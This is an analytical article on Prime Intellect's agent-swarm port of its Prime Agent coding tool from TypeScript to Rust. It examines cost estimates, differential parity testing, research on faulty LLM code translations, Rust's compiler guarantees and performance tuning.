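The average number of agents active at once is roughly the total number of agents times their average working time, divided by the length of the run, which was two weeks, or 336 hours. If the 2,209 agents worked for six hours on average, about 39 were active at once (2,209 × 6 / 336). For 200 to be active throughout, they would have had to work for an average of about 30 hours each. The company hasn't said how long its agents worked, so the average number active could be anything up to 200.

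The number of tasks is also unclear. If every task used four new agents and there were no other agents, 1,981 agents would have handled about 495 tasks. The root agent would then have merged one about every 40 minutes, which seems manageable. The true number could be lower, because agents also audited the old program and made plans, and a rejected feature may have received a new reviewer. It could be higher if agents worked on several tasks each.

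The 16,758 messages come to one every 72 seconds over two weeks. If most of them had gone to one root agent, it would hardly have had time for anything else. The company evidently avoided this by placing other coordinators under the root agent. According to its caption, the diagram in the post merges these "planning and fleet coordinators" into the central parent. The count of 2,209 includes only the agents visible in the diagram, so the full number may be slightly higher.

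### Two different sandbox counts

Thomas and colleagues write that the agents used more than 10,000 sandboxes for compiling and testing, but one co-author wrote of "hundreds" in a separate message about the project.

The two figures are consistent if 10,000 is the total number of sandboxes and "hundreds" is the number running at once. The workflow uses many sandboxes because each verification starts in a fresh one, and a rejected feature needs another after every repair. Ten thousand sandboxes come to about 4.5 per agent, or 30 new ones per hour.

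The number of sandboxes running at once depends on how long each one lasted. If they lasted an hour on average and the agents started them at a steady rate, only about 30 would have been running at a time. For 200 to be running on average, each would have had to last nearly seven hours, which is long for a test. The agents more likely started many sandboxes in bursts, for example when a shared component was finished and dozens of features could be tested, in which case "hundreds" would describe the busiest periods. This is a guess, and the author may have been imprecise.

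### What the tokens would have cost

Prime Intellect has not published what the rewrite cost or what share of its tokens was new input, repeated input or output. The split affects the cost because the prices differ widely. When GLM-5.3 came out, Z.ai charged $1.40 per million tokens of new input, $4.40 for output and $0.26 for cached input, which the service has already processed and stored. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives the same prices for input and output and a cache discount of 81%. Z.ai still charged these rates on 4 October, just after the recorded sessions end, according to *GLM 5.3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

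Cached input is cheaper because the service avoids repeating work. *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents* (Cai, Frye and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model builds up a large internal state as it reads its input. If the service keeps that state, it needs to process only the new text on the next turn.

The share of the rewrite's input that came from the cache is unknown, so the table gives two rough estimates of the cost. The first row is based on *agent swarm*, a documentation page from Doubleword, which sells model access. It describes a run in which 95% of an agent's 27.7 million tokens were cached input. The row uses that share and assumes 4% new input and 1% output. The second row uses 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output, a mix that Qubrid AI's *GLM-5.3-Flash Pricing* treats as standard. Both rows apply Z.ai's prices to all 228.7 billion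 tokens.

| Cached input / new input / output | Cost with the cache discount | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% / 4% / 1% | $79,000 | $327,000 |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | $206,000 | $389,000 |

The first mix, at about $36 per agent, is probably closer for agents that work through hundreds of turns. Each percentage point that moves from cached input to output adds about $9,500 to the total. Doubleword's run was also a single agent with one long history, whereas a swarm starts many new sessions, and the first input of each is charged at full price. The service may also delete an agent's stored state if the agent waits hours for a message.

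Other providers charged less than Z.ai. On 4 October, InferenceNet offered GLM-5.3 at $0.05 for new input, $0.04 for cached input and $4.40 for output, which would reduce the cost of the first mix to about $19,000. Prime Intellect charges $1.20, $0.10 and $4.00 for the successor model, GLM-5.4, according to *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). At those prices, the first mix would cost about $42,000.

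Prime Intellect ran the model on its own service, so its actual expense was hardware and electricity. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B* estimates a hardware cost of $0.012 per million tokens for coding agents on Nvidia's GB300 systems, at the rates the largest cloud companies pay. At that cost, the whole rewrite would come to about $2,700. This is close to a minimum, because it assumes very efficient hardware with enough other work to keep it busy.

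All these estimates price every token at GLM-5.3's rates, although the reviewing model may have cost more. They also leave out the cost of the sandboxes, the two machines and the time of the people who set up the checks and made decisions with the root agent.

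## How the Rust version was checked against the original

Before the root agent merged a feature, a verifier ran parity checks on it to test whether the Rust program behaved like the TypeScript one. Thomas and colleagues describe four kinds of check, which cover the screens the user sees, the records and requests the harness produces, the messages the daemon exchanges with other programs, and the list of features.

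A port is easier to check than new software because the old program supplies the right answer for almost any input. Suppose a developer wants to test how a session list handles 300 saved sessions, two of them with the same name. A script can open those sessions in both the old program and the port and compare the results, whereas the developer of a new program would first have to decide what the list should show. Since nobody has to work out the right answer, a computer can generate and run thousands of such cases.

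A differential test gives two programs the same input and compares what they do. W. M. McKeeman described the method in 1998 in *Differential Testing for Software*. It compares only behaviour visible from outside the programs, so they can be written in different languages. Ordinary tests often call functions inside a program, and a test that calls a TypeScript function can't simply call its Rust replacement. Willison (2026) notes that the developers of Bun, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs, could reuse their tests for a Rust port because the tests were TypeScript programs.

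The TypeScript version can't serve as a reference where the company wanted the Rust version to behave differently. It didn't run on Windows, so it couldn't show how Prime Agent should behave there, and it couldn't show how to confine a crash to one session. In such cases someone has to specify the right behaviour, as for new software.

### Why the comparison needed a scripted model

A language model can reply differently to the same request. If both versions of Prime Agent had called GLM-5.3 with the same task, the model might have listed a folder in one run and opened a file in the other. The screens and histories would have differed from then on, and nobody could have told which differences came from the harness.

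Thomas and colleagues connected both versions to a scripted stand-in for the model, which returns prepared replies. For example, the stand-in might send Python code that counts the files in a folder. Each version runs the code in its kernel, sends back the result and receives a prepared sentence that reports the number. Because both versions receive identical replies, any difference between them must come from the harness or from something else that varies, such as the clock. The stand-in also uses no paid tokens and can return replies that real models rarely give, such as malformed ones.

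Because the prepared replies don't depend on the request, this test can miss faults in the requests. If the Rust version left out the user's question, a real model would give an irrelevant answer, but the stand-in would return the same prepared reply and the two screens would match. To catch such a fault, the test must also compare the two versions' requests.

### Terminal frames and the slash menu

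The test suite took both versions of Prime Agent through the same steps in a terminal and compared their frames. A frame is the content of the terminal window at one moment, a grid of cells that each hold one character and its colours. The tests covered launching the program, slash menus, tool calls, compaction, the view of running agents, session resume, subagents and recovery from a crash.

A slash menu is the list of commands that opens when the user types a slash. The October post includes a picture of the two versions' menus side by side, with the differing cells in amber. In this invented example, each description has 20 cells, and the two versions shorten a long one differently:

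```text
TypeScript    /compact  Shorten the convers…
Rust          /compact  Shorten the conve...
Difference                               ^^^
```

Only three of the 1,920 cells differ, a difference a person could easily overlook. The script reports their position, and the implementer finds that the TypeScript code ends shortened text with a single ellipsis character, while the Rust code uses three full stops. After a small correction, the frames match.

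The menu may still contain a fault. JavaScript measures text length in 16-bit units, while Rust's standard length function counts bytes. An English letter counts as one in both, but a common Chinese character counts as one in JavaScript and three in Rust. If the implementer used Rust's function to decide where to shorten descriptions, Chinese descriptions would lose most of their text, but English ones would look right and a test that used only English would pass.

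Some differences between frames are harmless, such as those in a session's identifier, the time of day or the position of a moving progress symbol, which rarely match between runs. The suite has to make these values the same in both versions or ignore the cells that contain them, and ignored cells can hide real faults. The comparison also misses anything that happens between two captured frames, such as a flicker or a slow response to a key. Thomas and colleagues don't say whether the comparison included colours.

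### Session transcripts and model requests

Thomas and colleagues also compared the session transcripts (the stored histories of what happened) and the requests to the model provider from the same runs. This check can find faults that never appear on the screen. For example, after compaction the harness should send a summary in place of the old conversation. If the conversation has 60,000 tokens and the summary has 2,000, a version that sends both uses 62,000 tokens on the next turn instead of 2,000. The user pays more, and the context soon fills up again.

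Differences in a transcript may cause problems only much later. For example, if the Rust version failed to record which agent had started a subagent, the run could finish normally, but the daemon might be unable to rebuild the tree of agents after a crash.

A match shows that a real model would have received the same text at the same points in those runs, but not what the harness would do after a reply that isn't in the scripts. Prime Agent can also call models from more than 20 providers, which don't all use the same request format. A stand-in that imitates one format can't reveal a mistake in another, and the post doesn't say how many formats the suite covered.

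### Message types of the daemon protocol

Prime Agent's windows communicate with the daemon through a protocol, a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange. Other programs can connect through ACP, presumably the Agent Client Protocol, which code editors use to control agents. Thomas and colleagues report that they checked every message type in the daemon protocol against the TypeScript implementation.

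Field names are one reason this is necessary. TypeScript programmers usually write `lastActive`, while Rust programmers write `last_active`. An agent that follows Rust's convention could change the name in the message as well. The Rust daemon and a Rust window could still exchange messages, but a program written for the old version would look for `lastActive` and not find it.

A protocol has a limited number of message types, so a check can cover all of them, but it can't cover every possible screen or conversation. Even so, a message can have the right form and arrive at the wrong time. For example, if the daemon reports that an agent is idle before sending the end of the agent's answer, another program may stop listening too early. According to the post, the rewrite also made the daemon protocol more consistent, so the company must have changed some of it on purpose. Someone then had to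 decide whether each difference from the original was an improvement or a mistake.

### The audit of features

Scripted flows can't cover a whole interface, so agents also went through the TypeScript product component by component and marked each one as matching, partial or missing in the Rust version. For example, if the old model menu could filter by provider and the new one couldn't, an agent might mark the menu as partial. This review produced a list of remaining work, including features that had no test.

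Thomas and colleagues write that they had "an objective check for every kind of parity", but that description fits the other three checks better than the audit. In those three, people or agents choose which flows to test and which differences to ignore, but a program then makes the comparison and gives the same result every time. In the audit, an agent has to notice each feature, understand it and judge whether the new version does the same, and another agent might judge differently.

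Models can be lenient judges of code, as GLM-5.3 was in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. If 40 components were incomplete and the auditing agents passed 80% of them, they would wrongly mark 32 as matching. The real audit was probably more accurate than this, because the agents could compare each component with the original, and a missing command is easier to notice than a subtle error. Prime Intellect has not published how many components the agents examined or how often their verdicts were wrong. The audit would be more reliable if a component had to pass a differential test before being marked as matching.

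### The earlier work behind the method

Thomas and colleagues say their setup followed previous work on automatic Rust translation. They most likely mean *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026). Seth Karten co-wrote both papers, and the methods are very similar. In both, people only wrote the prompts and designed the tests.

The paper is about environments for reinforcement learning, which are simulated games or physical systems where a model learns by trial and error. Slow simulators slow down training, so the researchers had an agent write faster versions of five environments. The agent turned a Game Boy emulator with about 26,000 lines of source code into about 2,500 lines of Rust for $0.43. It also translated most of Pokémon Showdown, a battle simulator with more than 100,000 lines of TypeScript, into JAX, a system for fast computation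 on graphics processors.

The method tests a translation at four levels:

1. The agent translates one component and tests it alone.
2. Tests combine several components and check their results.
3. Both versions play complete games with the same random numbers and the same moves, and a program compares them after every step.
4. The researchers train a model in one version and measure how well it plays in the other.

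In the Pokémon translation, tests of single components caught 68% of the detected bugs, tests of combined components caught 24% and complete games caught 8%. Small tests also make a fault easier to locate. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent failed after 42 attempts when it could compare only complete runs. It could see that the movements were wrong but couldn't trace them to errors such as a force with the wrong sign. With tests at every level, it succeeded in five attempts. For the simple game Pong, tests at every level reduced the number of attempts only from 15 to 13.

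Prime Intellect's comparisons of screens and transcripts resemble the tests on complete games, because many components contribute to one frame. The planners' checks of individual features are more like the smaller tests. If the earlier results carry over, the feature checks probably found most of the bugs. But those results come from only two cases, HalfCheetah and Pong, and neither is much like a coding agent.

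The researchers report that all five translations passed the fourth level, but their HalfCheetah figures don't support this. A model trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in the reference version. The gap of 107 is larger than the margin of 100 they had set for equivalence. The Pokémon evidence is much stronger, with identical win rates in both versions.

They also warn that programs with unpredictable outside connections, such as network calls, may need extra work. Prime Agent makes such a connection whenever it calls a model. The scripted model removes this unpredictability during testing, but not in ordinary use.

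### How often translations pass and still differ

Agents can write Rust that compiles and passes its tests but behaves differently from the original. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined 11 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. Hassnain ran the original and translated programs on newly generated inputs and compared all their outputs, counting differences only when the C program's behaviour was well defined.

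All 11 systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects produced wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. Of the 126 translations, 86 had passed the systems' own checks. The table shows five of the systems.

| System | Translations tested | With a defect | Defective but accepted by the system's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 |
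| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 |

The systems translated different material, from single functions to whole programs, so the table can't be used to rank them. The share of faulty translations ranges from 2% to 24%.

For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposed the fault. VERT's Rust translation of a function for hexagonal numbers returns 9 for an input of 3, while the C original returns 15. One of VERT's checks passed whatever the code did, because the test could never reach its comparison. A SACTOR test printed that it had failed but returned the exit code for success, and the system read only the exit code. A team that looked only at the pass rate would not have noticed these faults in the checks.

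The checks generally caught a fault when they compared the full output on an input that exposed it. The results therefore support differential testing, but they also show that its value depends on the inputs. Hassnain recommends comparing the programs on inputs that the translating system never saw while repairing its code, because otherwise it may fix only the faults that the test reveals. Hassnain also recommends measuring how many faults a check can find by planting bugs in working code, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and running the check. Hassnain's own tests caught between 20% and 91% of planted bugs, depending on the system, so the translations probably contain more defects.

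Thomas and colleagues mention neither measure in their account of the parity checks. If the agents could run every test flow while they worked, a perfect score shows that they removed all the differences in those flows, but it is weaker evidence about other flows.

The figures from C can't be used as an estimate for Prime Agent. Some common defects, such as those caused by different ways of reading numbers, come from particular features of C, and most of the systems were much simpler than a swarm with reviewers and verifiers. Other mistakes could occur just as easily in a port from TypeScript. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) found one in a `switch` statement, which selects code according to a value. In both C and TypeScript, the program continues into the next case unless an instruction stops it, while Rust's `match` runs only one case. Suppose the Enter key saves a setting and then continues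 into the code for Escape, which closes the menu. A literal translation into Rust would save the setting but leave the menu open.

To avoid choosing inputs, Bai and Palit's tool treats them as unknown values and checks whether two functions give the same result for every possible input. In one comparison, it established this for 33 of the 38 functions that compiled, though the other five were not necessarily wrong. The method works on small functions, but nobody could apply it to a complete coding agent with a terminal, a network connection and hundreds of processes.

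### What the scripted flows miss

The August release notes, which NewReleases copied, describe bugs that Prime Agent had before the rewrite. A short test of normal use would have missed several of them. Version 0.7.4 fixed a fault that occurred when two spellings of a daemon's address differed only by an extra slash. Version 0.3.2 fixed searchable menus that kept their old scroll position after the user changed the search. A test would find that bug only if it scrolled before typing.

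Testers look for such rare inputs with fuzzing, in which a program generates many varied or random inputs. Differential fuzzing runs two programs on each input until their results differ or time runs out. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) makes clear that reaching the time limit means only that the search found no difference. The developers of Syzygy, another system in Hassnain's study, reported a million successful tests of a translated compression program, but every test input had at least ten characters, and the program failed on an empty file.

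Agents can help find inputs on which the original and the translation disagree. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a second agent for this. In one example, the agent improved its input generator several times and found four separate mismatches. *Kaizen* (2026) describes a system for scientific programs that also rewrites the original source code in equivalent ways and tests whether the model translates each variant correctly. Prime Intellect's reviewers also looked for reasons to reject a change, but they started from the code in the pull request.

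Problems that depend on timing are harder to test for. Before version 0.7.3, a supervising process on a Mac could lose control of its sessions after running for a long time, because macOS had deleted temporary files the process still needed. A one-minute test won't reproduce this unless someone already suspects the cause and deletes the files on purpose.

Concurrency, meaning several activities in progress at once, lets events happen in many different orders. Two processes with five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, and three can interleave in 756,756. Each run of a test tries only one order. If a fault appears in one of every 1,000 runs, 20 runs have a 2% chance of showing it, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs. Much of the old program's work shared a single event loop, which handles one event at a time. The Rust version can do more work simultaneously, so some of the orders it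 can produce may never have occurred in the old program.

Most security faults also go unnoticed in normal use. In version 0.7.3, the developers added authentication to certain requests within Prime Agent. If the Rust version accepted those requests without checking who sent them, legitimate requests would still succeed and the test would pass. To find the fault, someone has to send a request that the program should refuse.

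A differential test can also treat a bug fix as an error. Until version 0.3.2, trying to resume a session with an invalid identifier sent that identifier to the model as a prompt. If the agents had ported an earlier version, the test would have passed a port that copied this bug and flagged one that fixed it. Hassnain's rules have the same effect, and one of the 160 defects is a place where the Rust code behaves correctly and the C original does not.

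The original may also improve during the port. After several people published Rust versions of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, its lead developer Daniel Stenberg pointed out that curl had gained about 200 bug fixes in little more than three weeks and that none of the rewrites had them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Prime Intellect controlled both versions of Prime Agent and replaced the old one, so the Rust version would not keep falling behind. But Prime Agent had been changing quickly over the summer, so unless the company stopped work on the TypeScript version in September, the agents had to copy new corrections while they were still porting the old code.

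### What people did

Besides setting up the checks, people discussed priorities with the root agent, used the new version inside the company and directed the later work on missing features, reliability and the interface. Thomas and colleagues write that the checks let them "cut back on human review", which suggests they still reviewed some of the code.

Building the checks involved product decisions, including choosing the flows, writing or approving the model's scripted replies and deciding which differences were acceptable. Planners did part of this work for individual features, but people remained responsible for the overall design. Mistakes in the checks are serious because the agents treat the checks as their standard. If the suite ignored a whole row of the screen, thousands of tests could pass despite errors in that row.

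Employees found most of the bugs and differences that remained after the four checks by using the Rust version themselves. Real use mixes features in ways that scripts don't. For example, an employee might leave three sessions running overnight, close the laptop and resume one of them the next day from another window. The company also used recorded Prime Agent sessions to sort out bugs, which captured some of this variety without a person having to repeat every step.

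Internal use is a good way to find fairly common faults. If 40 employees each run five sessions a day, they will see a fault that occurs in one of every 500 sessions about every two and a half days. They would need about 500 days to see one that occurs in one of every 100,000 sessions. Employees may also have similar computers and habits, so they could miss faults that affect other users much more often.

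The post doesn't give the number of people involved, their hours or the number of bugs they found. The goal was "as little human intervention as possible", but without those figures nobody outside the company can tell how close the project came. Agents could have written nearly all of the code whether the rewrite needed a few days of human work or several people working full time for weeks.

### Bugs after the release

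It is also unclear how many regressions, or faults in things that used to work, users have found since 9 October. No count or independent report of them seems to have been published by early December 2026. That is only weak evidence that the port went well, because most users who find a small fault work around it or report it only to the developers.

The public repository is the best place to count the faults that the port introduced, but the number of bug reports alone would be misleading, because some will concern old bugs that the agents copied and others new features such as Windows support. To identify the port's own faults, someone can repeat the reported steps in the last TypeScript version. If the old version works and the new one fails, the port introduced the fault. The same steps can then become a new flow in the test suite.

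## Why Rust, and how the code was reorganised

Rewriting a program to behave just as it did before is worthwhile only if the new version is better in some other way. Thomas and colleagues say TypeScript helped them ship Prime Agent quickly, but they had four complaints: its types are optional and disappear at runtime, errors are passed as unchecked exceptions, heavy computation can delay keyboard input because both share a single event loop, and every process needs a JavaScript engine with a garbage collector.

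### Four complaints about TypeScript

The TypeScript compiler checks the types and then removes them, so the running program can't check data against them. Suppose a session file should store a token count as the number 2000, but an older version of the program saved it as text. The source code declares the count to be a number, and the compiler accepts this because it doesn't read the file. When the program adds 500, JavaScript joins the two as text and gets 2000500. A Rust program has to convert the file's contents into a number before using them as one, so it would report an error when it read the file. TypeScript programmers can add such checks, but the language doesn't require them. They can also turn off type checking for a value by giving it the type `any`.

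In TypeScript, a function that fails usually throws an exception, which passes up through the calling functions until one of them catches it. If none does, the process normally ends. A function's declaration doesn't list the exceptions it can throw, so the compiler can't warn a programmer who forgets to handle one. A Rust function that can fail normally returns a `Result`, which holds either a value or an error, and the caller has to allow for the error before using the value.

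The event loop handles one event at a time, so if the program spends 800 milliseconds reading a long session, letters typed during that time don't appear until it finishes. Prime Agent had a similar problem before its launch, which the developers fixed without changing languages. According to Prime Intellect's *PrimeIntellect-ai/prime-agent v0.2.0*, the notes for an early TypeScript release, they moved session loading off the event loop "so big sessions no longer freeze others". They also changed the loading code so that its running time grew only in proportion to a session's length.

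Rust makes such repairs easier because its threads, which run parts of a program at the same time, can share data directly, while JavaScript threads mostly have to exchange copies. But a Rust program will freeze in the same way if it reads a long session on the thread that handles the keyboard.

The JavaScript engine's garbage collector finds data the program can no longer reach and frees the memory. This takes processor time, and unused data occupies memory until the collector finds it. Prime Agent runs many processes, and each has the overhead of its own engine. If an engine needed 50 megabytes, for example, 40 processes would use 2 gigabytes for their engines alone. Rust programs need neither an engine nor a garbage collector, and Thomas and colleagues attribute most of their memory and startup gains to this.

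### Ownership, threads and enums

Rust needs no garbage collector because every value has one owner, usually a variable, and the compiler inserts code to free the value's memory where the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value, but at any moment either several borrowers may read it or one may change it. The compiler also works out each borrowed value's lifetime, the stretch of code in which it is valid.

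These rules also catch some mistakes unrelated to freeing memory. In TypeScript, a loop that deletes finished agents from a list while going through it can skip the agent after each deleted one. The Rust compiler rejects the usual form of this loop because it changes the list while still reading it.

The `Send` and `Sync` rules apply the same idea to threads. A type is `Send` if its values can safely move to another thread, and `Sync` if several threads can safely use one value at once. Suppose a program counts how many of its parts are using a session, so that it can free the session when the count reaches zero. Two threads both read a count of 2, and each adds one and writes 3, although the right number is 4. The count will then reach zero too early, and the program will free a session that is still in use. Rust's basic counter is neither `Send` nor `Sync`, so the compiler rejects code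 that gives a second thread access to it. The programmer has to use a slightly slower counter that makes each change in one indivisible step.

`Send` and `Sync` mostly guard against a danger that arises when a program uses several threads. The TypeScript version hardly needed this protection, because an event loop runs only one piece of code at a time.

An enum is a type with a fixed list of variants. In this invented example, someone has just added `Compacted` to the messages that the daemon can send, but two functions don't handle it yet:

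```rust
enum Message {
    Text(String),
    Idle,
    Compacted { tokens: u64 }, // new
}

fn on_screen(message: &Message) -> String {
    match message {
        Message::Text(text) => text.clone(),
        Message::Idle => "Waiting".to_string(),
    }
}

fn needs_saving(message: &Message) -> bool {
    match message {
        Message::Text(_) => true,
        Message::Idle => false,
    }
}
```

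The compiler reports both places (shortened here):

```text
error[E0004]: non-exhaustive patterns: `&Message::Compacted { .. }` not covered
  --> src/main.rs:8:11
error[E0004]: non-exhaustive patterns: `&Message::Compacted { .. }` not covered
  --> src/main.rs:15:11
```

The program won't compile until both functions handle the new message. TypeScript can make a similar check, but it depends on the project's settings and how the programmer wrote the function. Rust's check can also miss an unhandled message. If `needs_saving` ended with `_ => false`, where the underscore stands for any other message, the program would compile but never save a compaction.

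### Whether a strict compiler suits agents

Thomas and colleagues say the compiler's guarantees matter "when agents write most of the code". Matsakis (2026), in *RIIIR*, also argues that the compiler's guardrails make Rust well suited to code written with AI. Matsakis has long been one of Rust's designers and so is not neutral, but the reasoning is sound. A compiler error gives a file, a line and usually a cause, so the agent can correct the mistake on its next turn, before a reviewer or tester sees the code.

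The TypeScript compiler also gives this kind of feedback, so Rust's advantage is in catching mistakes that TypeScript's compiler misses. The bugs in Prime Agent's earlier releases give some idea of how many such mistakes there might be, because they all got past the TypeScript compiler. The table lists five of the eight fixes in Prime Intellect's *PrimeIntellect-ai/prime-agent v0.3.0*. The right-hand column is an estimate, because the notes describe each bug in only a line or two.

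| Bug in the TypeScript version | Would the Rust compiler have caught it? |
|---|---|
| The first token of an answer sometimes appeared twice | No, because a repeated message is still a valid message |
| The program looked for login details in the wrong order | No, because any order compiles |
| Aborting an automatic test left other processes running | No, because Rust doesn't by default stop a program that it started |
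| The daemon discarded a snapshot while still sending it | Perhaps, if the snapshot was in memory and the sending code had borrowed it |
| Replacing a supervising process caused fatal connection errors | Perhaps, because a `Result` makes the caller allow for the error |

Rust's compiler would probably have missed most of these. They are faults of logic or timing, which are common in a program that coordinates many processes.

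Threads can also deadlock, which `Send` and `Sync` don't prevent. If one thread has locked the session list and is waiting for the message queue, while another has locked the queue and is waiting for the list, both wait forever. A program with this fault still compiles. The compiler also can't detect a misread specification, because it has no access to the specification. Every faulty translation that Hassnain tested by running it had already passed the Rust compiler.

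Agents can also satisfy the compiler without solving the problem. Calling `unwrap()` on a `Result` returns the value, or crashes the thread if there was an error. An underscore in a `match` silences the error about missing cases. Thomas and colleagues check for suspect Rust code with Clippy and turn on its stricter "pedantic" rules, which they say add hundreds of checks. But that set doesn't include the rule against `unwrap()`, so a project has to turn it on separately.

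How much the compiler catches also depends on how the code uses types. If session and agent identifiers are both plain text, a function written for one will also accept the other. The compiler reports the mix-up only if each has its own type, so a good planner or reviewer would ask for separate types.

### Memory safety and unsafe code

Prime Agent was written in TypeScript, which is ordinarily memory-safe, meaning that it prevents a program from reading memory it has already freed or writing past the end of a list. Memory safety was therefore not a reason to move it to Rust, as it is for many projects. It was one reason for moving Bun from Zig.

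The port could even have introduced such faults. Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which permits operations that the compiler can't verify, such as many direct calls to the operating system. A program that controls terminals and processes on three operating systems probably needs some unsafe blocks, either in its own code or in libraries. Anyone can find them by searching the public code for `unsafe`, but must then read each one to judge whether it is correct. A project can forbid unsafe code in its own files with a one-line setting.

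In *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, Woolf (2026) set a similar limit, telling agents not to add unsafe code while they wrote and sped up Rust libraries. Woolf reports speedups of 2 to 20 times, depending on the kind of program. So agents can write fast Rust without unsafe code, at least for numerical work like Woolf's first example. Such programs rely far less on the operating system than Prime Agent does.

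### How well agents write Rust

Few experiments directly compare agents writing Rust with agents writing TypeScript. One is Endoh's *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, from March 2026. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a small version of Git and then extended it, 20 times in each language. The table shows the totals for both phases, so each language has 40 runs.

| Language | Runs that passed | Average time | Average cost | Lines of code |
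|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 40 of 40 | 81 seconds | $0.39 | 248 |
| Rust | 38 of 40 | 114 seconds | $0.54 | 303 |
| TypeScript | 40 of 40 | 133 seconds | $0.62 | 310 |

The differences between Rust and TypeScript could easily be due to chance. The Rust times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55 seconds, and two failures in 40 runs are too few to establish a lower success rate. In one of the failures, the agent wrongly concluded that the tests were at fault.

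TypeScript cost about 60% more than JavaScript, although the two differ mainly in their types. Part of the gap may come from setting up a new project, since TypeScript took 94% longer in the first phase but only 40% longer when the agent extended existing code. Prime Intellect was already using TypeScript's type checks, so on this evidence the move to Rust should not have made its agents much slower or more expensive.

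Endoh acknowledges a bias from helping to develop Ruby, one of the fastest languages in the test. Endoh also accepts that strict types may be worthwhile in larger programs, which a 300-line task can't show. Endoh suggests starting in a flexible language and moving to a stricter one as the project matures, which is easier now that agents can translate the code. Prime Intellect did much the same in moving from TypeScript to Rust, though TypeScript already has types.

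*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) measured how many tokens agents produce in different languages. Five models solved the same 100 problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. After adjustment for difficulty, the language had a significant effect on output tokens for OCaml, Rust and Java, and the effect was largest for OCaml. In unfamiliar languages, agents repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile. Each failed attempt uses more tokens, so a strict compiler's feedback increases token use even when it leads to correct code.

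Work on existing Rust projects is closer to what Prime Intellect's agents did once the first components were in place. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) collected 500 real tasks from 34 Rust projects, and the best system solved 28.6% of them. The agents tested had trouble understanding how a whole project fitted together and satisfying Rust's strict rules on types. But the best system used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, so the score is weak evidence about agents in autumn 2026. Toub (2026) reports in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that agents had by then helped to produce 800,000 lines of Rust for GitHub's Copilot.

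Agents can now write large Rust programs. Nobody seems to have given agents the same large task in both Rust and TypeScript, so it is still unknown whether they make fewer mistakes in Rust.

### Nine crates and smaller files

Thomas and colleagues had the agents restructure the program instead of translating it file by file, and expect much of the long-term benefit to come from the new structure. The new code is divided into nine crates, which are Rust's units for packaging code. Cargo, Rust's build tool, enforces one-way dependencies between them. If the daemon's crate uses the crate for saved sessions, the session crate can't use the daemon's, even indirectly. The crate for the terminal interface depends on only one other, which holds the types that all parts share.

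An agent that changes a menu therefore needs to understand at most two crates, and can largely ignore how the daemon stores sessions. The limits apply only between crates, so files within one crate can still have circular dependencies.

The largest source file now has about 2,500 lines, compared with about 15,000 in TypeScript. At ten tokens per line, an agent reading the whole file would add 25,000 tokens to its context instead of 150,000, and those tokens would remain there on every later turn. Smaller files also make it less likely that two agents change the same lines. But file length is a crude measure of quality, because splitting a file doesn't necessarily make its code less tangled.

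The company could have made most of these changes in TypeScript, which also has ways to enforce one-way dependencies, but the rewrite was a convenient time to make them because the agents had to write every file anyway. The new structure made the port harder to review than a literal translation, in which a reviewer can put each old function next to its replacement. Here, an old function's work may be spread over several crates. The reorganisation did not affect the comparisons of screens and transcripts.

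### Crash isolation, the protocol and Windows

Thomas and colleagues also credit the rewrite with confining crashes to one session. This protection comes from the operating system, which keeps processes apart whatever language they are written in, and the TypeScript version already used it to separate whole trees of sessions. Rust helps because each process uses less memory. A tree of 100 agents used to need one worker process and now needs 100. With the 50-megabyte engine assumed earlier, 100 JavaScript workers would use 5 gigabytes before doing any work. However, a session that uses up the machine's memory can still bring down others.

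The daemon protocol had reached a second version by the 0.3.0 release, and the rewrite made it more consistent. The daemon and the terminal interface presumably take their message definitions from the crate of shared types. If so, adding a message type causes errors like those in the example above wherever a `match` in either program omits it. Code editors that connect to Prime Agent are separate programs, so their developers don't get these errors and must learn of the change another way.

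Windows support, still in beta, is due more to the redesign than to Rust, since TypeScript programs can run on Windows too. Supporting Windows is difficult because it handles processes, terminals and file paths differently from Linux and macOS. Rust programmers can mark code for one operating system, and the compiler leaves it out when building for another. A Linux build can therefore succeed despite a type error in the Windows code, and agents working in Linux sandboxes would have had to check the Windows version separately to find it.

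## What the speed and memory figures measure

Once the Rust version worked, Prime Intellect had 228 agents make it faster and reduce its memory use. Thomas and colleagues call this hillclimbing, which means repeatedly changing the code and keeping the changes that improve a measured score. The agents used benchmarks (repeatable performance tests) and traces (recordings of real Prime Agent sessions).

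### How agents tune a program

Suppose a saved session takes 400 milliseconds to open. An agent finds that the program formats all 3,000 messages, although the window shows only 20. It changes the code to format just those 20, and the time falls to 90 milliseconds. If the parity checks still pass, the agent keeps the change. Next it tries reading the file in larger blocks. The time is now 91 milliseconds, so it discards that change and tries something else.

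Hillclimbing can get stuck when a better design needs two changes and the first one alone makes the program slower. An agent that keeps only improvements will discard the first change and never try the second. It can also keep useless changes, because running times vary. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, an agent that tries 40 of them has an 87% chance of keeping at least one.

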